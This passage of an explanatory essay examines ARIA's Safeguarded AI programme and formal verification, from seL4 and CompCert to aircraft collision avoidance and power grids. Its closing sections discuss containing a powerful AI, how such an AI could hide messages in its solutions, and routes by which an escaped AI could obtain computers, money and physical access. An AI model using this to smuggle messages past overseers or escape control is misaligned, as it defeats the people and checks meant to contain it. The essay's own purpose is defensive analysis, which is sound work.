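| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets such a specification would not be economically competitive | A learned controller for an important complex system, tested in simulation, with a proven safety bound and better performance than uncertified controllers |
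| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI, because companies would adopt ordinary AI instead | An organisation that uses one in its real operations |

Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds. The AI had to beat existing operations on performance and robustness. His suggestions included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating 5G channels. None of these needs a model that runs from physics to society, so even complete success would have tested only part of the larger idea.

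Dalrymple also hoped to change how companies and governments compete over AI. In his simplified game-theoretic model, rivals believe that making superhuman AI safe this way would take 30 years, and that using AI only with such guarantees would meanwhile earn 3% of what unrestricted AI could. Given those beliefs, none of them wants to cooperate. He thought a successful programme could change their estimates to 13 years and 6%, which would make cooperating rational for each rival that expected the others to cooperate.

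In a later version of the plan, he relaxed the standard of proof for the machine-learning strand. Besides sound bounds, he would accept estimates guaranteed to be correct only in the limit, for example with unlimited computation, if the method included adversarial training. Before reaching that limit, such an estimate may be too low, so it can't replace an upper bound on the probability of harm.

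### What the teams produced

ARIA funded 22 theory projects to jointly produce a single dissertation-length document defining the languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. The grants included three to the University of Oxford: £682,000 for a project on the mathematics of probability, £234,000 for one on certifying AI agents, and £85,000 for one on communication between autonomous processes. By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the projects as active and seven as closed.

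The results include Capucci and Myers' rules for combining stability proofs and Giacobbe and colleagues' neural certificates for circuits, which the programme partly funded. These are advances in joining and finding proofs, but neither is a model of a real system at several scales. Fernando Rosas's project on "multi-scale compositional abstractions" at the University of Sussex is the closest to that goal, and it was still active in August.

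ARIA set aside £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice to applicants. The projects were to last 27 to 30 months, with a decision after a year on whether to continue. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wants a database in which AI agents can store models and proofs and work on them in parallel. The database could refuse a change submitted without a proof that it followed the database's rules. If one agent raised the number of patients a ward may admit while another relied on the old limit, the database would identify the broken limit when they tried to merge their work. In November 2026, ARIA's programme page described the teams as still building and testing the software.

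The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams worked on applications. ARIA had invited proposals on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, among other fields. It gives the most detail about a team studying the supply of medicines. That team, led by the heads of a start-up called HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and chose the most promising uses for the method. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test tools.

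ARIA's page gives no measured improvement or proven risk bound for this project, or for any in energy, clinical trials or telecommunications. This lack of results counts less against the work because Dalrymple designed the first phase for learning what users needed and drafting models by hand. The teams were to build working systems in a second phase, which never took place.

### Why the plan changed

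In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. ARIA had planned to give one non-profit organisation £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget. In a first phase, it funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues shortly before the deadline that he would probably select none of them. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA redirected the £18 million to tooling.

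Dalrymple's reason was that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for would soon be developed without its funding. He was right about proof search. But the cancelled strand was also meant to show that a provably safe controller could compete with an ordinary one in a complex physical system, and better proof search does not show that. The programme has therefore left the second objection in the table largely untested.

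ARIA later dropped the second phase of the applications strand as well, at least for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Projects already under way could finish, and a few might receive extensions. ARIA said it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. It said this plan depended on the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk models openly, which rapid progress had proved wrong. A gatekeeper protects the public much less when people can get an equally capable AI without one, which is a serious problem for the strategy but doesn't affect whether the proofs would work.

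Around this time, Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, took over as director. In her revised thesis of May 2026, she gives two reasons for the new direction: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient to AI-related threats.

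Neither reason is a finding that multi-scale models fail. ARIA stopped the work before the planned tests in physical domains, so the programme provides no evidence that the method works outside software and little evidence that it would fail there.

### Starting with software

The new plan begins with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's first idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send signals over the internet instead of dedicated wires. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, was a precedent. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes how it produced verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

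One reason for this choice is urgency, because AI is making it easier to find and exploit flaws in software. The other, which ARIA gives in its May 2026 call for proposals, is that attacks made purely by "sending bits through wires" have a bounded set of routes, which people can in principle describe completely in a world model. If a proof shows that a program can only behave as intended, such an attacker has no flaws to exploit.

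ARIA keeps the problem bounded by leaving out deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power consumption revealing a secret. It estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even perfect proofs would therefore leave more than half of that cost, much of which involves people and organisations.

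Even so, a computer has several levels of description. ARIA wants proofs that extend from the source code to the compiled program, the processor's instructions and eventually the circuit design, because an attacker can exploit any level below the verified one. Some of these levels still lack an exact model. Manufacturers typically define a processor's instructions only in hundreds of pages of prose, and people discover the ambiguities when two chips behave differently.

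Progress here has been fast. According to the call, verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 software libraries. A month later, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how AI agents at Google DeepMind had proved key security properties of the code behind the messaging protocol Signal. The proofs link the protocol's guarantees to the individual machine instructions that implement them.

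This is a proof across levels of description for a widely used product. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, roughly 250 for every line that people have to trust. The trusted part is about 26,000 lines and consists of the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions. The researchers could write it because engineers had designed the processor to follow definite rules.

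ARIA's projects will also test how often a correct proof rests on an inadequate model. Teams work in eight-week cycles, spending the first six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent team then attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. According to the call, a specification may be incomplete, the list of possible attacks may have gaps, and assumptions may fail in use. Every successful attack on a verified component should expose one of these flaws or a bug in the proof checker.

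By November 2026, ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. According to the funding call, the first projects were due to start in September, so it is too early to judge their results.

### From correctness to consistency

After cybersecurity, Ammann wants to move on to richer systems as the tools improve, starting with software together with the chips it runs on, then medical devices, transport and energy. For climate, epidemics, ecosystems and the macroeconomy, the programme would aim to make scientific models more formal and easier to audit and combine, rather than to certify an AI to act on its own. The evidence in these fields is mixed and the causes are uncertain, so Ammann writes that the work may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to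 consistency".

She does not define the two terms, but an epidemic model can show the difference. Suppose the model adds 60 people a day to the infected and removes only 50 from the healthy. The total grows by ten people a day, so a verifier can prove that the model breaks its own rule that the population is constant. It can also catch a model that passes weekly hospital admissions to another model that needs daily ones, provided both state their units. These mistakes are common and damaging, and finding them doesn't require knowledge of the real epidemic.

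Correctness does require it. Two consistent models may make opposite predictions about whether an outbreak will fade or grow. A verifier that checks only consistency has to accept both, so its approval puts no upper limit on the probability of harm. Such a verifier could still help experts trace a disagreement between forecasts to the assumption that causes it.

The change is smaller than it appears, because the 2024 thesis also proposed epidemic models mainly as an aid to human decisions. But Dalrymple had named epidemics among the systems for which specialists would write quantitative safety specifications. Ammann writes tentatively and argues from the nature of the evidence in these fields, not from a failed experiment. Still, Ammann concedes much of what critics say about the higher scales: nobody yet knows how to show that a model of a society is correct enough to support a guarantee.

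The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann has left open whether ARIA will invite another round of applications that year, so a demonstration in a physical domain is still possible. A team chosen then would have less than a year to complete one.

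## In which domains could such guarantees work?

ARIA's 2024 thesis for Safeguarded AI lists seven criteria for choosing a domain, two of which determine whether a guarantee is possible. Dalrymple wants the domain to be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail, though it may still be difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts". He also wants it to be predictable in principle, "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions".

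The other five criteria concern whether a demonstration would be convincing and useful. The problem should come in several sizes, from almost trivial to far beyond present methods, so that a team can see which sizes its method can handle. The team should also have an existing method to compare its own with. The domain should be one where AI is not yet used because it isn't reliable enough, and where mastery would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Finally, the team needs unbiased data or a plan for dealing with the bias.

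Some candidates on Dalrymple's list, such as weather prediction and long-term research planning, fit the first two criteria badly. Chaos limits weather prediction to a few weeks, and nobody can know the results of research in advance.

### Six questions to ask of a domain

Dalrymple's two conditions leave out several things that can defeat a proof, such as hidden connections between scales and people who react to what the AI does. A fuller test asks:

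- Does anyone know the laws that govern the system, including how strong each effect can be?
- Did engineers design the interfaces between its scales, so that each scale passes only a few known quantities to the next?
- Do errors shrink over time, either naturally or because a controller corrects them?
- Can sensors measure the state soon enough to correct a mistake?
- Can the operator limit what the surroundings do to the system?
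- Does safety depend on few people who might anticipate the AI or try to exploit it?

The answers in the table are rough judgements about typical tasks in each domain.

| Domain | Known laws | Designed interfaces | Shrinking errors | Measurable state | Limited surroundings | Few strategic people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes | Yes | No error to grow, if the rules are exact | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the proof covers every input |
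| Chips | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Aircraft | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, under control | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Power grids | Yes | Partly | Within limits | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Medical devices | For the device | For the device | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Epidemics | Partly | No | Not while cases rise | Late | No | No |
| Economies | No | Rarely | Unclear | Late | No | No |

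Software does well on the last question, even though attackers are as strategic as anyone, because a proof can cover every input an attacker might send. No one can specify every move a voter or an investor might make, so a proof can't cover them all.

Whether a guarantee can work depends on what it covers, as medical devices show. Suppose an insulin pump is proven to give at most two units per dose. A patient's blood glucose is 8 millimoles per litre, and anything below 4 is dangerous. If each unit lowers glucose by at most 2, the dose is safe. But exercise can make the body more sensitive to insulin, and if each unit lowers glucose by 3, the level falls to 2. Engineers can prove the dose limit from the pump's design. Glucose also depends on how the patient's body responds, which the design doesn't determine, so a proof that glucose stays safe needs either a cautious limit on sensitivity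 or a sensor that stops the pump in time.

### Computing, where engineers designed the layers

A programmer can usually ignore transistors, because engineers built the processor to follow fixed rules whatever happens inside it. A proof about software can rely on these rules because they are exact.

The seL4 microkernel is one of the best-known examples. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always behave as an abstract specification requires. They worked through three layers: the specification, a more detailed version containing all the data structures, and the C code. Each layer does only what the one above allows, so, as with a sound abstraction, many facts proved about the specification also hold for the code.

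According to slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research institute behind the project, the proof rules out buffer overflows, division by zero and infinite loops in the kernel, among other errors, but does not imply that the kernel is "secure".

Klein and colleagues designed the kernel so that they could prove things about it, whereas nobody can simplify an economy in this way before modelling it. Klein's team moved device drivers and decisions about memory allocation out of the kernel. They considered only single-processor computers and kept interrupts mostly switched off while the kernel ran, because proofs about simultaneous activities are much harder.

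The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler (which translates C into machine code), the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were all correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output on some types of processor, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust that no device overwrites the kernel's memory directly.

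A later proof that secrets do not leak between programs assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The seL4 team acknowledges that this is false because the model omits timing. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that use timing differences to read secrets on many common processors. The attacks used a channel that the theorem did not cover, so they did not contradict it.

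CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. The proofs took considerable effort; Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that they have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

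In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published the results of testing CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 bugs across all the compilers, but the wrong results they found in CompCert came only from parts that the proof did not cover. After the developers fixed these, testing for about six years of processor time found no further case in which CompCert silently produced wrong code.

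One of the faults in CompCert lay at the boundary with the layer below. A certain processor instruction has room only for numbers up to about 32,000. The compiler's proof was correct, but it relied on a model of the processor that left out this limit, so the compiler sometimes used a larger number. The next program in the chain rejected the faulty instruction, so no harm resulted.

HACMS, the DARPA programme that ARIA took as a precedent, tested whether verified software could protect a whole vehicle. In one trial, expert attackers had six weeks to take over an unmanned helicopter. The organisers gave them control of a non-essential part of its computer, which handled a camera, but the attackers could not break out of it to reach the flight controls. According to Ammann, the verified components in the programme's trials included seL4.

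These proofs covered properties of the software, such as the separation between programs. They did not establish that the helicopter would avoid hillsides or that an authorised operator would give it sensible orders. Those claims would require a model of flight and assumptions about the operator.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

The proofs that Anthropic announced in October 2026 cover far more code than the seL4 proof but establish less about each program. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by using small test programs to feed them huge numbers of random inputs. Claude turned such tests into theorems about every possible input up to a set size.

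EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A Russian-language article by OpenNET (2026) adds that a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

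These proofs rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different standard library, glibc. The choice of processor and library makes a large difference to the work involved. A routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the version that glibc selects for the x86 processor Leip's team used.

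Leip's team began work in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a proof covering a run of an x86 program from launch to exit. The proof assumes one specific processor model, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the program. It also allows the program to crash while starting up. Each of these conditions is narrow enough for an engineer to check or work on, which is an advantage over an assumption like "people will follow medical advice".

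It is too early to know how Claude's proofs will hold up in use, but the statement they prove leaves out many faults. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. For example, a payment program could refund every customer twice without ever crashing.

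To rule out logic bugs, someone has to write those rules down. Claude proved that the zlib compression code in Linux follows its published standard, but most software has no standard of that quality. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI's tendency to invent things does little harm in this field, because the checker rejects every invalid proof. But it also accepts valid proofs of inadequate claims. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a formal-verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and its assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but does not automatically trust a system because someone calls it formally verified.

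### Aircraft that must not collide

Collision avoidance is a good physical test of such guarantees, because the laws of motion are well known and the danger is over within about a minute. Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. Engineers commonly define a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (about 30 metres) vertically of each other.

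Suppose two airliners approach head-on at the same height, and the system tells one of them to climb. Its pilot reacts within five seconds, accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, and then climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, or 7.6 metres per second. Once the pilot reacts, the aircraft needs 3.1 seconds to reach that rate of climb and 2.4 more to get 30 metres above its original height, so eleven seconds' warning is enough if the other aircraft stays level. At a combined speed of 900 knots, the two would be about 5 kilometres apart when the pilot received the warning.

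This calculation needs no model of the engines, the passengers or the weather a week ahead, but it does need an assumption about the other aircraft. If that aircraft might also climb at 7.6 metres per second, no amount of warning would be enough. Engineers solved this by making the two aircraft's systems communicate, so that one issues an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. Because this link is part of the design, nobody has to predict what the other pilot will choose.

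The remaining assumption is that pilots obey the collision-avoidance system. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. An air traffic controller had told one crew to descend just before their system issued an instruction to climb. They followed the controller, while the other crew also descended, following their own system. International rules now state more clearly that pilots must follow the system. Aviation can make this assumption more reliable by training a small number of professionals, which isn't possible for the whole population in an epidemic.

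In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues formally proved from which positions and speeds each kind of advice is safe, and a computer checked the proof. Their main theorem assumes that the other aircraft keeps flying straight at a constant speed. They compared their results with ACAS X, a system then under development for the American aviation authority, and found cases where its advice conflicted with the theorem. Some of these conflicts need not lead to an accident, because the system can correct its advice a moment later. The researchers extended the proof to allow for such corrections.

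ACAS X is also a useful precedent for guaranteed-safe AI because its designers used a computer to optimise the advice instead of writing every rule by hand. Jeannin and colleagues could check that advice against simple physics without understanding why the optimisation produced it. Their proof covers only the danger of coming too close to another aircraft, not other dangers such as running out of fuel.

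### Power grids, a partial case

On a power grid, engineers can prove strong results about the next minute but much weaker ones about the next month. The British grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz. If a power station fails, the other generators slow down as they make up the difference, and the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

f₀ ΔP / (2E),

where f₀ is 50 hertz, ΔP is the lost power and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machinery. With 200 gigajoules of stored energy, losing 1 gigawatt makes the frequency fall by 0.125 hertz per second.

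If reserves replace the lost power steadily over T seconds, the frequency drops by a total of about f₀ ΔP T / (4E). If gas turbines take ten seconds to respond, it falls by 0.63 hertz, to 49.37 hertz. If batteries respond within one second, it falls by 0.06 hertz. In both cases it stays well above 48.8 hertz, where automatic equipment begins to cut off customers. The drop is the same whether a storm, a broken turbine or a strike caused the loss, so the verifier does not need to model any of them.

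A safety guarantee for a power grid needs an upper limit on how much power the grid can lose at once. On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid operator was holding about 1,000 megawatts of reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected. After a lightning strike, an offshore wind farm and part of a gas-fired power station disconnected. Many small generators also disconnected because their protective equipment reacted to the disturbance. The total loss reached almost 1,900 megawatts, the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and more than a million customers lost power. Some trains also shut down and could not restart until a technician arrived.

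The physics of the frequency calculation was correct that day, but the limit on the loss was wrong. Small generators are hard to include because there are so many of them, with different owners and settings. Dalrymple implicitly acknowledges that even a grid operator does not know the whole system it controls, since he lists keeping network models up to date, for example as people install rooftop solar panels, among the possible applications of guaranteed-safe AI.

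People's effect on the grid is easier to predict than their effect on an epidemic, because the demand of millions of households averages out. This fails when something makes households act together, such as a price signal that starts every home battery at once. A grid operator can limit such effects through its contracts with large users, but has less control over a heatwave or a fuel shortage.

Even where engineers know all the equations, a proof may be hard to find. Ammann writes that it may be infeasible to prove explicitly that a grid controlled by a neural network is stable, and suggests neural certificates as an alternative. In 2021, Hongkai Dai and colleagues certified a neural controller for a simulated drone with 12 state variables, but a national grid has thousands. A realistic first guarantee would therefore use a model that represents the grid as a few large regions. The guarantee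 might be that the frequency will stay above 49 hertz for the next minute after any loss of supply up to a stated size, with simple automatic equipment ready to take over.

### Are the exceptions enough?

Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a world model only moves the problem applies even to these domains, but moving it can help. The seL4 team replaced checking thousands of lines of code with checking a short list of assumptions. The Überlingen crash and the 2019 blackout show that such a list can still contain a serious mistake. But the list also helps investigators know where to look, and engineers can correct the assumption afterwards.

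Moving the problem helps much less when the new task is harder than the old one. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of DNA synthesis machines that would have to prove their products safe for humans, which he estimates would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro has since explained that he and Tegmark assumed a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would only have to prove that it never made anything else.

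Engineers could probably build such a machine, and it would block many dangerous orders. But all the biological judgments would then go into the list, which no proof covers. The board would have to judge each new sequence by ordinary scientific means, and researchers who need sequences nobody has made before would have to wait.

Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI have also proposed a way to show that a virus cannot infect people. They would check every pair of one viral protein and one protein on the surface of human cells for an interaction that could let the virus in. This requires modelling a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius rather than a whole body. If the virus has 20 proteins and human cells have about 3,000 surface proteins, there are about 60,000 pairs to check.

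That number is manageable, but nobody can yet calculate a reliable bound for each pair. The check's defenders acknowledge that it would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It would not cover DNA that makes a bacterium produce a poison. The proposal considerably narrows the gap between molecules and disease for one kind of threat, but does not close it for biology in general.

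One critic objects that advocates call the approach important because general AI is dangerous, but feasible because it works in closed, well-understood domains. If so, the two arguments are about different systems. The public worries about AI that talks to millions of people, and nobody knows how to write a formal specification for safe conversation.

The published reply to critics accepts much of this, describing guaranteed-safe AI as unsuited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It recommends the approach for domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. The aim is to keep a powerful AI contained while people use it to solve problems whose solutions they can check, with no promise that the AI will have good goals.

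The AI inside the container can be general even though each task is narrow. The container must also prevent the AI from hiding messages in its solutions. The reply suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Most useful tasks have many correct solutions, so a weaker limit is more realistic. If a delivery problem has 1,000 equally good timetables, the AI's choice among them can convey about ten bits.

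The reply also argues that many narrow guarantees could together provide broad coverage, because the same tools could produce a separate guarantee for each application. This is plausible for similar applications, such as software libraries. But the same tools would not be enough to extend the method from grids to economies, because too little is known about how economies behave.

Containment only works on the AI systems that people choose to contain. Hatfield-Dodds points out that machine learning will probably outperform explicitly written software at many tasks, so companies will have a reason to use it directly. He adds that a few lines of code can turn a tool that only answers questions into an agent, by prompting it for the next action and carrying out the answer.

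### Protecting the world instead of the AI

The best argument for starting with narrow domains is that guarantees there would offer some protection even from AIs whose developers took no precautions. An AI that escapes human control would probably need computers to run on, money, and access to machines that affect the physical world. If defenders verify the software that protects these things, the AI has fewer ways to obtain them. The same measures protect against human criminals, and against thieves who want to steal a powerful AI from the company that built it.

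An AI that finds software flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, and defenders who repair one flaw may leave others. A formal proof can remove a whole class of flaws at once, so even a more intelligent attacker gains nothing by searching for them. The attackers in the HACMS trial faced something close to this situation.

How much this reduces the overall danger depends on the routes that remain. In the earlier example of an AI with 100 independent routes, each with a 5% chance of working, closing 40 of them would lower its chance of succeeding at least once only from 99.4% to 95.4%. Verified software therefore cannot be the only defence against a determined AI. The calculation overstates the danger in one respect, because failed attempts can alert people, who may stop the AI before it tries the rest. Digital routes may also deserve priority, because an attack that works on one computer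 can work on millions within hours.

An AI may also be able to cause harm without breaking into a system. A company that lets an AI agent run its payments has already given it access, and payment software that works perfectly will still carry out the agent's harmful instructions. To prevent that, someone would have to specify which payments are acceptable. It is easy to prove that payments will stay under a daily cap, but proving that they won't finance something dangerous requires a model of what the recipients will do with the money.

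*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, with a plan for getting people to adopt the verified versions. Larger programs would rely on other defences that are faster to deploy. Adoption deserves as much attention as proof, because Claude's theorems about RISC-V code do not protect computers that run a different version of the same library.
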